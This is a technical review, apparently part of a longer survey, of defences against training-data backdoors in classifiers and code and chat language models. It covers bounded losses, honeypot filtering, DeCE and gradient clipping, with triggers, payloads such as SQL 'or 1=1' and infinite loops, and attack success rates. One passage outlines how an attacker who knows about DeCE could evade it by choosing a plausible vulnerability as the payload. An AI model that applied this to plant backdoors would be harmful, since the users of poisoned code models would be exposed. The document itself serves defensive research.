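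A pretrained model starts with a high p on many clean samples, so a label that contradicts its pretraining is hard by comparison. This fits the results of Zhu, Qin and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. It also fits the results of generalized cross-entropy, a bounded loss, on the same code models. It brought the average ASR close to zero on four of the five, and the average was 18% on the fifth, CodeGen. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers were also slow to learn Narcissus and the sparse noise pattern.

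Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, show that a single pretrained model can contain both cases, depending on the layer. They took a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative and poisoned 5% of the sentences with the word "bb". They then kept the parameters of RoBERTa, a language model, fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time.

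On the lower layers, the classifier fitted the poisoned sentences quickly and did much worse on the clean ones. On layers 1 and 4, it had overfitted the poison after 300 steps of 32 sentences, or about 480 poisoned examples. The lower layers mainly represent words and phrases, which is enough to spot the trigger "bb", but judging a review requires its meaning, which emerges in the higher layers. Even a trigger that rewrites the sentence in biblical style was easy to detect from the lower layers. Fine-tuning the whole model lets it use the higher layers for the clean task, so it can fit the clean sentences faster than the poisoned ones.

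This suggests that the difficulty of the task matters as much as the difficulty of the trigger. The same trigger can be easier to learn than a task that the available features can't solve, but harder than one that the model has nearly mastered.

### Using a bounded loss to learn the backdoor

Some defenders deliberately produce the easy case, using an idea from work on shortcuts in unpoisoned data. In a set of coloured digits where most sevens are red, for example, a network can learn to identify sevens by colour alone. *Learning from Failure* (2020) describes a way to prevent this with two networks. The first trains with generalized cross-entropy so that it relies on the shortcut as much as possible. The second trains with cross-entropy but gives extra weight to samples that are difficult for the first, such as blue sevens.

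Zhang and Sabuncu designed generalized cross-entropy to favour easy samples because, with random label errors, the easy samples are the clean ones. *Learning from Failure* also favours easy samples, but does so to train a deliberately biased network. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) applies this method to X-rays whose source predicts the diagnosis too often. A network trained with generalized cross-entropy quickly fitted the images for which the source predicted the diagnosis, and its loss stayed much higher on the others. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) compares cross-entropy and generalized cross-entropy for training the biased network and finds that generalized cross-entropy gives better results in the final, debiased network.

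Tang and colleagues use nearly the same arrangement against backdoors, although they credit the loss to Zhang and Sabuncu and to a later paper on fairness. They attach a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer of a pretrained language model. It consists of one transformer layer and an output layer, and it trains with generalized cross-entropy at q = 0.5. After one epoch of warm-up, it decides which samples the main model may learn from. For each sample, the training program computes

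W = (honeypot's cross-entropy loss on the sample) / (main model's average loss over the last 100 steps)

and the main model ignores the sample if W is below 0.1.

Suppose the main model is still guessing between two classes, with an average loss of 0.69. If the honeypot gives a poisoned sentence p = 0.99, the sentence has a loss of 0.01 and a W of 0.015, so the main model skips it. A clean sentence at p = 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 and a W of 0.74, so the main model learns from it. As the main model learns, its average loss falls and W rises further for clean sentences. After training, the defender removes the honeypot.

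Tang and colleagues trained the honeypot with values of q from 0.1 to 0.7, where lower values bring the loss closer to ordinary cross-entropy, its limit at q = 0. As q increased, the honeypot learned the poisoned samples faster and its loss on clean samples rose higher. Very high values made training unstable, so they chose 0.5. This is direct evidence that a bounded loss can speed up the learning of a backdoor.

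The loss is probably not the main reason the defence works. With two classes, an uninformed classifier gives clean labels a probability of about 0.5. Even if the poisoned samples are already near p = 1, a loss with q = 0.5 multiplies their gradient relative to that of clean samples by only about 1.4 at any one step. The position of the honeypot seems to matter more. The ASR stayed below 10% with the honeypot on any layer from 0 to 3 and rose from layer 4 to layer 6. Tang and colleagues did not report the ASR for a honeypot trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

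The figures below are the final attack success rates (ASRs) on the film-review sentences, averaged over three runs, with a version of RoBERTa as the main model.

| Trigger | No defence | Moderate-fitting | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100% | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 52.2% | 7.7% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 60.5% | 20.9% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 100% | 59.1% | 22.9% |

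The honeypot lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Across three datasets and four language models, the attack success rate ranged from 3.6% to 30.1%. The threshold for W has to be chosen carefully, because at 0.05 the attack success rate for the inserted word rose to 35%, and at 0.4 clean accuracy fell to 84%.

Tang and colleagues also tried to break their defence by making the poison harder to learn. When half of the sentences with the trigger kept their correct labels, like the cover samples described earlier, the ASR was 18.3% with the honeypot and 93.9% without it. This did less damage than it does to anti-backdoor learning, probably because clean samples can't easily overtake poisoned ones in a classifier that takes input only from the first layer.

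### Making poisoned samples hard

The opposite strategy is to train the model so that the attacker's labels conflict with what it has learned. Huang and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2022, in which the network learns features before it learns labels. The network first trains on the images alone, learning to give similar features to differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same picture. A patched horse should then have features similar to those of other horses, since no label has tied the patch to "dog". The defender freezes these features and trains only the final part of the network on the labels, using symmetric cross-entropy. The poisoned samples stand out because their loss is high. Finally, the defender discards the labels of the highest-loss samples but keeps their images for further training.

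Most of the separation must come from the features, with symmetric cross-entropy contributing only part of it. The loss discounts badly fitted samples only mildly. For a given set of predictions, it also ranks samples in the same order as any other loss that falls as p rises, so it can help only by changing what the final layers learn.

Guo and colleagues tested decoupled training and a simpler method of their own, label consistency. In label consistency, a network trains first on 100 clean images and then on the poisoned dataset, where at each step it learns only from samples whose label matches its prediction. Other samples get a weight of zero, much like in Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss, so the experiment is close to a direct test of when discounting works. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method identified.

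| Attack | Poisoned share of data | Label consistency | Decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels | 5% | 1% | 99% |
| Patch, wrong labels | 0.3% | 5% | 100% |
| Blended pattern, wrong labels, with cover samples | 5% | 98% | 97% |
| Blended pattern, wrong labels, with cover samples | 0.3% | 95% | 100% |
| High-frequency pattern, correct labels | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| High-frequency pattern, correct labels | 0.3% | 0% | 64% |

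Label consistency succeeds only in the attack with cover samples, where the model learns the clean images first. To check that the cover samples were the cause, Guo and colleagues repeated the patch attack at 5% with and without them. The method produced a clean model with cover samples and a backdoored one without. More surprisingly, the method still missed 95% of the poison in the patch attack at 0.3%, where it was less clear that the model learned the poison before the clean images. A small number of poisoned samples therefore does not by itself make them hard enough to learn for the method to reject them.

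Decoupled training makes wrongly labelled samples hard to fit however many there are, but it also flagged about half of the clean images in every test. Guo and colleagues reach a high detection rate on all six rows only by combining label consistency with a different filter, which flags images whose features lie far from those of the 100 clean ones.

### Poisoned samples with correct labels

Neither method in the table handles the clean-label attack well. In the earlier example, the attacker puts the patch only on real dogs. Once the model can recognise dogs, it gives "dog" a high probability on these images with or without the patch, so a bounded loss gives them the same weight as other dogs. If both groups are at p = 0.9, the 50 poisoned samples supply 5% of the gradient under both cross-entropy and generalized cross-entropy. When the model also starts to use the patch, p for the poisoned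 images rises above p for ordinary dogs, and the bounded loss gives them more weight.

Turner and colleagues strengthened this attack by making the dogs harder to recognise, which also causes a bounded loss to discount the images somewhat. Suppose the alteration lowers p on the poisoned dogs to 0.3 while clean samples stay at 0.9. The poisoned dogs' share of the gradient is then 27% under cross-entropy and 15% under generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7. The bounded loss removes about half of their share, compared with more than nine tenths in the hard case with wrong labels. The attacker can also adjust the alteration to keep p well above 0.01.

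The discount may also be short-lived. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* included the altered images among its nine attacks, and at 10% poisoning their loss was almost zero after two epochs. The alteration hides the dog but leaves the patch visible, so the model quickly learns the patch instead, and the poisoned images are then easier to fit than the clean ones.

Learning features without labels doesn't solve the problem. At 5% poisoning, decoupled training flagged only 30% of the poisoned images but 51% of the clean ones. Guo and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attacker can plant this kind of trigger during the label-free stage. If all the images with a certain pattern show the same class, the network can group them by that pattern.

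### Why the share of the gradient can mislead

The calculations above measure a backdoor's strength by the poisoned samples' share of the total gradient. Experiments by Souly and colleagues give a reason not to rely on that share. Their 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor at every model size, even though the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

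With twenty times as many clean samples, the worked example would have 19,000 clean and 50 poisoned ones. In the hard case, this lowers the poisoned share under cross-entropy from 11.5% to 0.6%, about as much as switching to the bounded loss did. But the extra clean text did not protect the larger models, which suggests that a share that low is not enough to stop a backdoor. One reason is that, as explained earlier, clean samples do not oppose the training of a neuron that responds only to the trigger.

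In the code experiments, the number of poisoned samples also seems to matter more than their share. Yang and colleagues remark that 1% poisoning was often too little on the small datasets (16 examples) but sufficient on the large one (467 examples).

A bounded loss can still help by shrinking the gradient from each poisoned sample, which extra clean data can't do. When the model gives the poisoned target a probability of p = 0.01, generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reduces that gradient to 4% of its value under cross-entropy. By this measure, 250 poisoned samples would be equivalent to only 10 under cross-entropy, far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor. But Adam rescales small gradients, so it would undo much of this reduction for any parameter that only poisoned samples affect. The protection also shrinks as the model learns the poisoned targets. At p = 0.3,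 the same 250 samples would already be equivalent to 108.

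## Does deceptive cross-entropy stop backdoors in language models?

Yang and colleagues designed deceptive cross-entropy (DeCE) to keep code models from learning a trigger. It changes only the training loss, so it is the most direct test of the claim that bounding the gradient stops a backdoor. DeCE almost always works in their own experiments, but it mostly fails in two comparisons by other teams.

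### How the loss works

Ordinary cross-entropy compares the model's prediction with the label. DeCE first moves the prediction part of the way towards the label and computes the loss from the result, so a bad prediction looks better than it is. For each token, the blended prediction is

p′ = a p + (1 − a) y′, with a = α^epoch

where α is slightly below 1 and y′ is the smoothed label,

y′ = (1 − ε) y + ε/V

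for a vocabulary of V tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy between y′ and p′, averaged over the tokens of the text. By default, α is 0.99 and ε is 0.1. Because a shrinks with every epoch, the blend contains more and more of the label as training goes on.

Without smoothing, only the term for the label remains:

L = −log(ap + 1 − a)

This loss cannot exceed −log(1 − a), which is 4.6 in epoch 1 and 1.7 in epoch 20. Its slope with respect to p is −a/(ap + 1 − a), which at p = 0 has a magnitude of 99 in epoch 1 and 4.5 in epoch 20. Multiplying the size of the slope by p gives the sample weight relative to cross-entropy:

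ap / (ap + 1 − a)

The weight is one half when ap equals 1 − a. With α = 0.99, it takes these values:

| Epoch | p at which the weight is one half | Weight at p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

In the first few epochs, DeCE is close to ordinary cross-entropy, except on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. By epoch 20, it reduces the weight of tokens about as strongly as generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7. Smoothing changes these weights only slightly, but it puts the minimum of the loss at a label probability of about 0.9, so DeCE limits the model's confidence on both clean and poisoned tokens.

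The discount grows during training, so the schedule suits a model that learns the clean task first and the trigger later. But a model can also learn the trigger early. When Yang and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy on a small dataset that contained the trigger word "bb", the attack success rate (ASR) jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch. In that epoch, DeCE halves the gradient only when p is as low as 0.03. It can therefore stop the attack only if the malicious code begins with a token to which the model assigns an even lower probability.

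How long the discount delays learning follows from the simple model used earlier, in which the log-odds of a label rise at each step by its label-logit gradient. The inverse of the weight is 1 + (1 − a)/(ap). The time needed to reach p = 0.5 is therefore the sum of two terms:

T(DeCE) = T(cross-entropy) + [(1 − a)/a] × T(loss 1 − p)

Keeping a fixed at its value for the given epoch gives these numbers of steps:

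| Starting p | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 4 | DeCE, epoch 20 | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 18 | 49 | 233 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 111 | 421 | 2,240 | 10,017 |

Early in training, DeCE barely affects how fast the model learns a label to which it initially assigns a probability of 0.1, but it slows learning by a factor of eleven when that probability is 0.0001. Its protection therefore depends heavily on how unlikely the attacker's output is under the model. A malicious fragment should be easy to learn if it is plausible in context, and hard to learn if no programmer would write it there.

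Yang and colleagues do not state whether the first epoch in the formula is numbered 0 or 1. If it is 0, a equals 1 throughout that epoch, and the model trains with ordinary label-smoothed cross-entropy, which has no bound. This hardly matters over 20 epochs, but they trained on their largest datasets for only two, so the loss would have been unbounded for half of that training.

The schedule also advances by epoch rather than by training sample. A model trained for one epoch on a huge dataset therefore uses only the first row of the table of weights, however many poisoned samples the dataset contains.

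### The results on code models

Yang and colleagues tested DeCE with five code models of 125 million to 350 million parameters on three datasets. In Lyra and Pisces, the model writes Python or Java code containing a database query. Each of these datasets has 1,600 training samples and 200 test samples. Bugs2Fix, in which the model repairs faulty Java functions, has 46,680 training samples and 5,835 test samples. The researchers trained the models for 20 epochs on Lyra and Pisces and for two on Bugs2Fix.

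The attacker poisoned 5% of Lyra and Pisces so that the model would add "or 1=1" to the query. The triggers were the word "bb" inserted once, the same word inserted three times, and a fixed sentence structure. In Bugs2Fix, the attacker poisoned 1% of the samples so that the repaired function would contain an infinite loop. Here the triggers were a changed function name, a useless line of code ("dead code"), and variable names adapted to each input to be hard to spot.

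DeCE was compared with four other methods. Three of them, like DeCE, change only how the model trains: generalized cross-entropy, moderate-fitting (which lowers the learning rate), and In-trust loss (which adjusts how much training relies on each label). The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for each model, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger.

| Model | No defence | In-trust | Moderate-fitting | Generalized | DeCE |
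|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 65.5 | 37.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 57.6 | 41.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CodeGen | 93.2 | 93.3 | 47.3 | 9.8 | 0 |
| CodeT5 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 20.6 | 10.1 | 0.01 |
| CodeT5p | 96.6 | 98.8 | 40.2 | 10.7 | 0.01 |

With DeCE, the attack success rate was exactly zero in 43 of the 45 runs. In the other two, the model produced the infinite loop for about three of the 5,835 test functions.

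The fourth competitor, backdoor keyword identification, deletes training samples that contain suspicious words and then retrains the model. With the word "bb" inserted three times, the defense raised CodeBERT's ASR on Lyra from 57% to 94%. Yang and colleagues explain that when the filter removes clean samples by mistake, poisoned samples make up a larger share of the remaining data.

Generalized cross-entropy did nearly as well as DeCE in most runs. Its high average ASRs for CodeT5 and CodeT5p each come from a single attack. With the dead-code trigger, the ASR was 91% on CodeT5 and 96% on CodeT5p, close to the 99% and 97% without a defence. On the other eight attacks, both models had an ASR of zero. CodeGen's failures were milder but spread over more attacks, with a maximum ASR of 29%.

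Generalized cross-entropy's effect on clean-input performance also varied by model. With CodeT5 on Lyra and a single "bb" as the trigger, BLEU (overlap with a reference solution) was 74.7 without a defence, 71.7 with DeCE and 57.0 with generalized cross-entropy. For CodeT5p in the same test, all three scores were between 75 and 76. In the CodeT5 run, DeCE also lowered a version of BLEU that takes account of the syntax and meaning of code, from 80.0 to 73.6.

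In-trust loss failed almost completely on the three stronger models. It is usually defined as a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropy and a second term that relies partly on the model's own prediction. The cross-entropy term is a plausible reason for the failures, because it keeps pulling the model towards a label however improbable the label is, just as it does in symmetric cross-entropy. But Yang and colleagues give neither the formula nor the weights they used. This explanation also doesn't account for the run with CodeBERT on Lyra and "bb" inserted three times, where In-trust loss cut the ASR from 57% to 9% while BLEU fell from 56 to 41. In that run, the model seems to have learned both the clean task and the backdoor badly.

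DeCE also worked on larger models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGeeX, CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters, on Lyra with 5% poisoning. Without a defence, the ASR was between 90% and 99.5%. With DeCE, it was zero in all nine runs, and BLEU changed by less than 1.5 points.

They then trained three models for two epochs on CodeHarmony, a set of 15,800 programming tasks, and ran the generated programs against test cases.

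| Model | ASR on HumanEval, no defence | ASR with DeCE | Problems solved, no defence | Problems solved with DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5p, 220M | 75.6% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| CodeGen, 350M | 98.8% | 2.4% | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 26.8% | 31.7% |

HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems, so an ASR of 1.2% means the attack succeeded on two of them. The share of poisoned samples in this experiment is unclear because the paper gives it as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.

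The classification results are harder to accept at face value. Yang and colleagues trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to recognise badly designed code ("code smells"), with 1% of the samples poisoned. With DeCE, the ASR was 0.00% in every run, while accuracy on clean inputs was about 85%. At that accuracy, a classifier mislabels about one clean input in seven. Some of these errors should put inputs in the attacker's target class even if the trigger has no effect, which would raise the ASR above zero. The ASR could be exactly zero if every error put an input outside the target class, or if the calculation left out inputs that the model already misclassified without the trigger, but the paper mentions neither possibility.

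### How far the bound explains the result

All of these results come from one random seed. This matters little for the ASR, because a single lucky run can't produce 43 zeros. The test sets are small but sufficient. Most of the reported rates for Lyra correspond to whole numbers out of 165 triggered inputs, and a model that fails on none of 165 inputs very likely has a true failure rate below 2%.

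The single seed is a bigger problem for clean performance. CodeBERT scored 60.6 BLEU on Lyra with no poison. With a single "bb" as the trigger, it scored 45.4 at 2% poisoning and 55.8 at 5%. GraphCodeBERT had an ASR of 64% on Pisces when 1% of the data contained three "bb" triggers and 38% when 5% did. More poison shouldn't make the clean task easier or the backdoor weaker, so these swings are probably due to chance. The swing in BLEU is larger than most of the BLEU differences between DeCE and the other losses.

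Even if DeCE reliably lowers the ASR, the reason could be its bound, its weaker gradient on improbable tokens at the values of p that occur in practice, label smoothing, or slower learning in general. The experiments can separate some of these explanations.

Smoothing does not seem to be the reason. When Yang and colleagues varied ε and α for three models on Lyra, ε had little effect on the ASR, while raising α raised both the ASR and BLEU. As α approaches 1, the blending disappears and only smoothing is left. This agrees with the earlier calculation that smoothing lowers a model's confidence on a poisoned sample without changing the predicted token.

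Removing the smoothing (ε = 0) to test the blending alone reduced BLEU to zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, but the formula only partly supports that explanation. A token with p = 0.5 keeps 98% of its cross-entropy gradient in epoch 1 and 69% in epoch 20. A model that starts with almost no probability on the right tokens might fail to learn, but CodeT5 already predicts much of a program before fine-tuning. Numerical error is another possible cause, because without smoothing the loss multiplies zero by the logarithm of a number that the computer may round to zero. The description of the experiment is also confusing because it calls α = 1 the setting without smoothing and ε = 0 the setting without blending, which is the reverse of what the formulas imply.

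Slower learning explains part of the result. Moderate-fitting lowers the learning rate but keeps ordinary cross-entropy, which has no bound, and it still brought the ASR to zero or close to it in many runs. On CodeT5p and Lyra, with "bb" inserted once, it left an ASR of 0.6% and a BLEU score of 72.9, compared with zero and 75.5 for DeCE. With "bb" inserted three times, the ASR rose to 70% under moderate-fitting but stayed at zero under DeCE. Reducing the gradient on improbable tokens therefore seems to work better than reducing the overall learning rate.

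The dead-code attack shows that bounding the loss is not enough to stop a backdoor, because generalized cross-entropy is bounded and failed. This result is also hard to explain by sample weights. If q was 0.7, a common value in work on noisy labels, generalized cross-entropy would keep 0.16% of the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.0001. DeCE would keep 1% in epoch 1 and 0.5% in epoch 2, the last epoch of training on Bugs2Fix. In the simple model, a token starting at that probability needs about 900 steps to reach one half under generalized cross-entropy and between 100 and 220 under DeCE. Generalized cross-entropy should therefore have delayed learning of the backdoor for longer, but only DeCE prevented it.

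A smaller q would remove the contradiction. At q = 0.1, generalized cross-entropy keeps 40% of the gradient at p = 0.0001, far more than DeCE does. But Yang and colleagues do not report q, and the paper they cite for the loss, by Ghosh and colleagues, is about mean absolute error. Without q, we can tell that one configuration beat another, but not which property of the losses made the difference.

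Training with a mixture of 99% DeCE and 1% ordinary cross-entropy would test the bound directly. The mixed loss has no upper limit, but each token's weight differs from its weight under DeCE by at most 0.01. If the ASR stayed near zero, the bound could not be the cause of the low ASR. If the ASR rose, even a small weight that never fades would be enough to plant a backdoor, and the bound would matter.

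Two other controls would help. One is to train with ordinary cross-entropy at a lower learning rate, chosen so that clean BLEU matches that of DeCE, which would measure the effect of slower learning fairly. The other is to record the probability of the first malicious token after each epoch, which would show whether DeCE keeps it low or only delays its rise. If DeCE only delays the rise, the backdoor should appear with enough training.

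### An attacker who knows the loss

Yang and colleagues discuss but did not test an attacker who knows that the defender uses DeCE. They expect that the attacker would poison more of the data, which might make the model learn the trigger from the start, but that this would also make the poisoning easier to notice.

Judging by the sample weight, an attacker could avoid needing extra poisoned samples by choosing a malicious output that the model already considers fairly probable. "or 1=1" doesn't belong in a sensible database query, nor does an infinite loop in a repaired function, but many real security holes look like ordinary code. A common one is pasting the user's input straight into the text of a query, and code models have been trained on many programs that do this. If the model gives the first token of such a pattern a probability of 0.2, DeCE keeps 95% of that token's gradient in epoch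 1 and 80% in epoch 5.

The defender has trouble adjusting the loss in response. Yang and colleagues recommend an α between 0.985 and 0.995. After 20 epochs, the weight falls to one half at p = 0.35 when α is 0.985 and at p = 0.11 when α is 0.995. A stronger discount reduces clean performance, and the defender can't tell how much it reduces the ASR, because measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger.

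DeCE can also be combined with other defences. Yang and colleagues paired it with one that has GPT-3.5 paraphrase each request before the code model receives it. They describe the combination as an improvement, but DeCE alone already had an ASR of zero in their tests, so paraphrasing could not lower it further. With CodeT5 on Lyra, adding the paraphrases lowered BLEU from 71.7 to 44.7. Judging whether a combination is worth that loss in BLEU would require testing it against an attack that gets past DeCE.

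### Chat models and correct labels

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, August 2026), an independent comparison, reports much less favourable results for DeCE. The researchers tested it on three general-purpose chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for four epochs on news topics (AG News), film reviews (SST-2) and a safety dataset (LLM-LAT), using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The triggers were a rare word, a natural phrase and a writing style, and each attack had a dirty-label and a clean-label version.

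Without a defence, the average ASR was 98% for dirty-label attacks and 95% for clean-label ones. With DeCE, the averages were as follows.

| Model | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 63.3% |

The individual results ranged from 41.5% to 69.0%. DeCE weakened every backdoor and removed none.

For dirty-label attacks, the formula offers a simple explanation. If a model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.05 on a negative film review with the trigger, DeCE with α = 0.99 would keep 83% of the gradient in epoch 1 and 55% in epoch 4. A classification task has only a few possible answers, so even a wrong one may have a much higher probability than a malicious token in the middle of a program. With α = 0.9, however, DeCE would keep only half the gradient in epoch 4 for a label with a probability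 of 0.52, and less for less likely labels, so it would heavily discount nearly every wrong label. Zeng and colleagues do not report their α, so readers cannot tell whether they tested a strong version of DeCE or one that barely differs from cross-entropy.

The clean-label results are harder to explain, because the model already gives the correct label a high probability. At p = 0.9 and α = 0.99, DeCE keeps 96% of the gradient even in epoch 4, so it should make almost no difference. Yet the ASR fell by 31 to 37 percentage points, not much less than the 38 to 46 points for dirty-label attacks. Discounting improbable labels can't explain most of that drop. A poorer overall fit could, and accuracy on clean inputs would help to test this, but Zeng and colleagues don't report it for the models trained with DeCE.

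The researchers explain the results by how models store the two kinds of backdoor. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activations into simpler features, to study the features that did most to push the model towards the attacker's answer. In dirty-label attacks, the most common type of these features was active only when the poisoned model read a triggered input. In clean-label attacks, the most common type also took part in normal processing. DeCE did slightly worse on clean-label attacks with all three models, which doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that it is better suited to those attacks because it reshapes the model's internal representations.

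Other defences had clearer strengths and weaknesses. On Llama, BEEAR and CRoW lowered the dirty-label ASR to about 16% but left the clean-label ASR above 85%. RepGuard had a dirty-label ASR of 92% and a clean-label ASR of 31%. Zeng and colleagues' method, which resets suspicious features to normal values while the model runs, kept the average ASR on Llama below 10% for both kinds of attack.

The baseline figures, measured without a defence, are also questionable, because they are identical to the decimal for all three models and conflict with other figures in the same paper. For the dirty-label attack with a rare word on the safety dataset, Llama's baseline ASR is 82.4% in the comparison of defences but 61.2% in the test of the team's own method. DeCE left an ASR of 49.8%, which is a reduction of 33 points from the first baseline or 11 from the second. The remaining ASR is high either way,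 so the choice of baseline changes how much DeCE appears to have helped but not the finding that it did not remove the backdoors.

### A malicious output that looks normal

The second comparison uses an attack whose output resembles the plausible outputs described above. Some code generators receive help from a smaller model that first writes out the solution in plain-language steps. In *GUARD*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of such a helper with an attack called SABER. The trigger is a word with two asterisks on each side, the usual way to mark bold text, and another model picks the word so that the marking looks natural. The malicious output is the original set of steps with only one operator changed, and the altered step is of a kind found in many correct solutions.

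They trained the helper for five epochs on 9,000 samples and measured the ASR on two test sets.

| Poisoned share | Test set | No defence | DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | HumanEval-CoT | 52.4% | 38.1% |
| 4% | OpenEval-CoT | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 6% | HumanEval-CoT | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| 6% | OpenEval-CoT | 72.7% | 68.2% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of inputs out of 21 and 22, although the full test sets have 164 and 178 samples. At 6% poisoning, DeCE therefore stopped the attack on one more input in each set. The largest improvement was three inputs, at 4% poisoning. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that DeCE affected the backdoor.

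DeCE did reduce clean performance. BLEU fell from about 46 to 16, a far bigger loss than in any experiment by Yang and colleagues. A drop this large suggests that something went wrong in training, such as an unsuitable α or an implementation error. Jin and colleagues do not give their settings for DeCE. They attribute its weak results to the stealth of the attack, but the small change in the output is a better explanation, because it leaves DeCE with few improbable tokens to discount. DeCE does not work by detecting triggers, so a hidden trigger should be no harder for it than an obvious one as long as the model learns both equally fast.

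Their own defence, GUARD, uses one language model to find suspicious training samples and another to rewrite them. It lowered the ASR to between 18% and 36%, with almost no loss in BLEU. The team that tested DeCE was also proposing a rival to it, as in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, and such teams have little reason to tune a competitor's settings carefully. The results of Yang and colleagues have a similar weakness that could favour DeCE, since they chose its settings themselves and did not report those for generalized cross-entropy.

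### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can also acquire something like a backdoor from clean data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for these natural backdoors in code models trained without poisoned samples. For each possible answer, they searched for a short sequence of tokens that, when added to ordinary inputs, would push the model towards that answer. Across 44 scenarios covering five kinds of code model, four tasks and 12 target answers, they found that natural backdoors were common. The triggers were weaker than planted ones but harder to separate from clean samples in the model's internal representations.

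They trace the problem partly to bias in the training data. If a certain variable name happens to appear mostly in faulty functions, a model trained to detect faults may learn to react to the name. They also varied seven factors in the training procedure and concluded that the procedure has little influence. They tried defences that act before, during or after training. The only one that worked consistently makes a trained model unlearn the triggers the search found.

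This is consistent with how the loss weights samples. Every label in such a dataset may be correct, and the variable name makes the correct label easier to predict. A loss like DeCE would down-weight these samples no more than any others, and would down-weight them less once the model had started to rely on the name.

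## Does limiting gradients directly protect against poisoning?

A defender can also keep cross-entropy and limit its gradients. Many training programs already use gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a chosen length, to prevent a single step from moving the parameters too far. The effect on poisoned samples depends on which gradient the program clips.

### Three ways to limit a gradient

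Batch clipping scales down the average gradient of a batch without changing its direction, so if poisoned samples supplied half of the gradient before clipping, they still supply half afterwards. Per-sample clipping limits the length of each sample's gradient to C before averaging, which changes the proportions. A third option is to change the loss so that the gradient shrinks as the label's predicted probability falls.

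This example again uses the 50,000 photographs with 2,500 patched images, and assumes that every image has a feature vector of length 10. When the model gives its preferred class a logit of 5 and the others 0, the final-layer gradient has length 13.7 for a patched horse labelled "dog" and 0.6 for a clean horse. The poisoned images' share is the sum of their gradient lengths divided by the sum for all images. The last row uses a bounded version of cross-entropy, explained below.

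| Operation | Share at logits of 5 and 0 | Share once the model is confident on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 99% |
| Batch clipping | 54% | 99% |
| Per-sample clipping, C = 1 | 8% | 83% |
| Per-sample clipping, C = 0.01 | 5% | 5% |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy, τ = 2 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

A limit of 1 works well in the first column but badly in the second, where the clean images' gradients have shrunk to about 0.01 while each poisoned image's gradient still has a length of 1. A limit of 0.01 gives all images gradients of about the same length and holds the poisoned images' share at 5%, but training then takes tiny steps. No limit brings the share below 5% here, because a clipped gradient keeps its length however improbable the label is.

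Per-sample clipping also sets no separate limit on the combined gradient of a group. If k poisoned samples pull in the same direction, their gradients can add up to k times the clipping limit C, or up to 2,500C for 2,500 samples. The same number of gradients in unrelated directions would add up to only about 50C, because the length of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. Samples that share a trigger can therefore have a much larger combined gradient than random errors under the same limit.

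### Why ordinary clipping fails against wrong labels

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that, for a linear model with two classes, clipping is not a general remedy even for random errors. Their model learns from one sample per step, so batch clipping and per-sample clipping are the same.

In that setting, clipping has the same effect as changing the loss. The two-class form of cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and its slope has size 1 − p. Capping the slope at 0.27 replaces the curve with a straight line wherever the margin is below 1. The result, called a Huberised loss, has the same weakness as Huber's loss in the table-measuring example, because a far-off observation's influence stops growing but never shrinks. With larger batches, clipping no longer corresponds to a simple change of loss, because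 how much it shortens one sample's gradient depends on the rest of the batch.

The proof relies on a small dataset that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio devised. Of the positive samples, a quarter lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (1/24, 5/24) and half at (1/24, −1/24). Each has a mirror image with a negative label. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate labels every point correctly.

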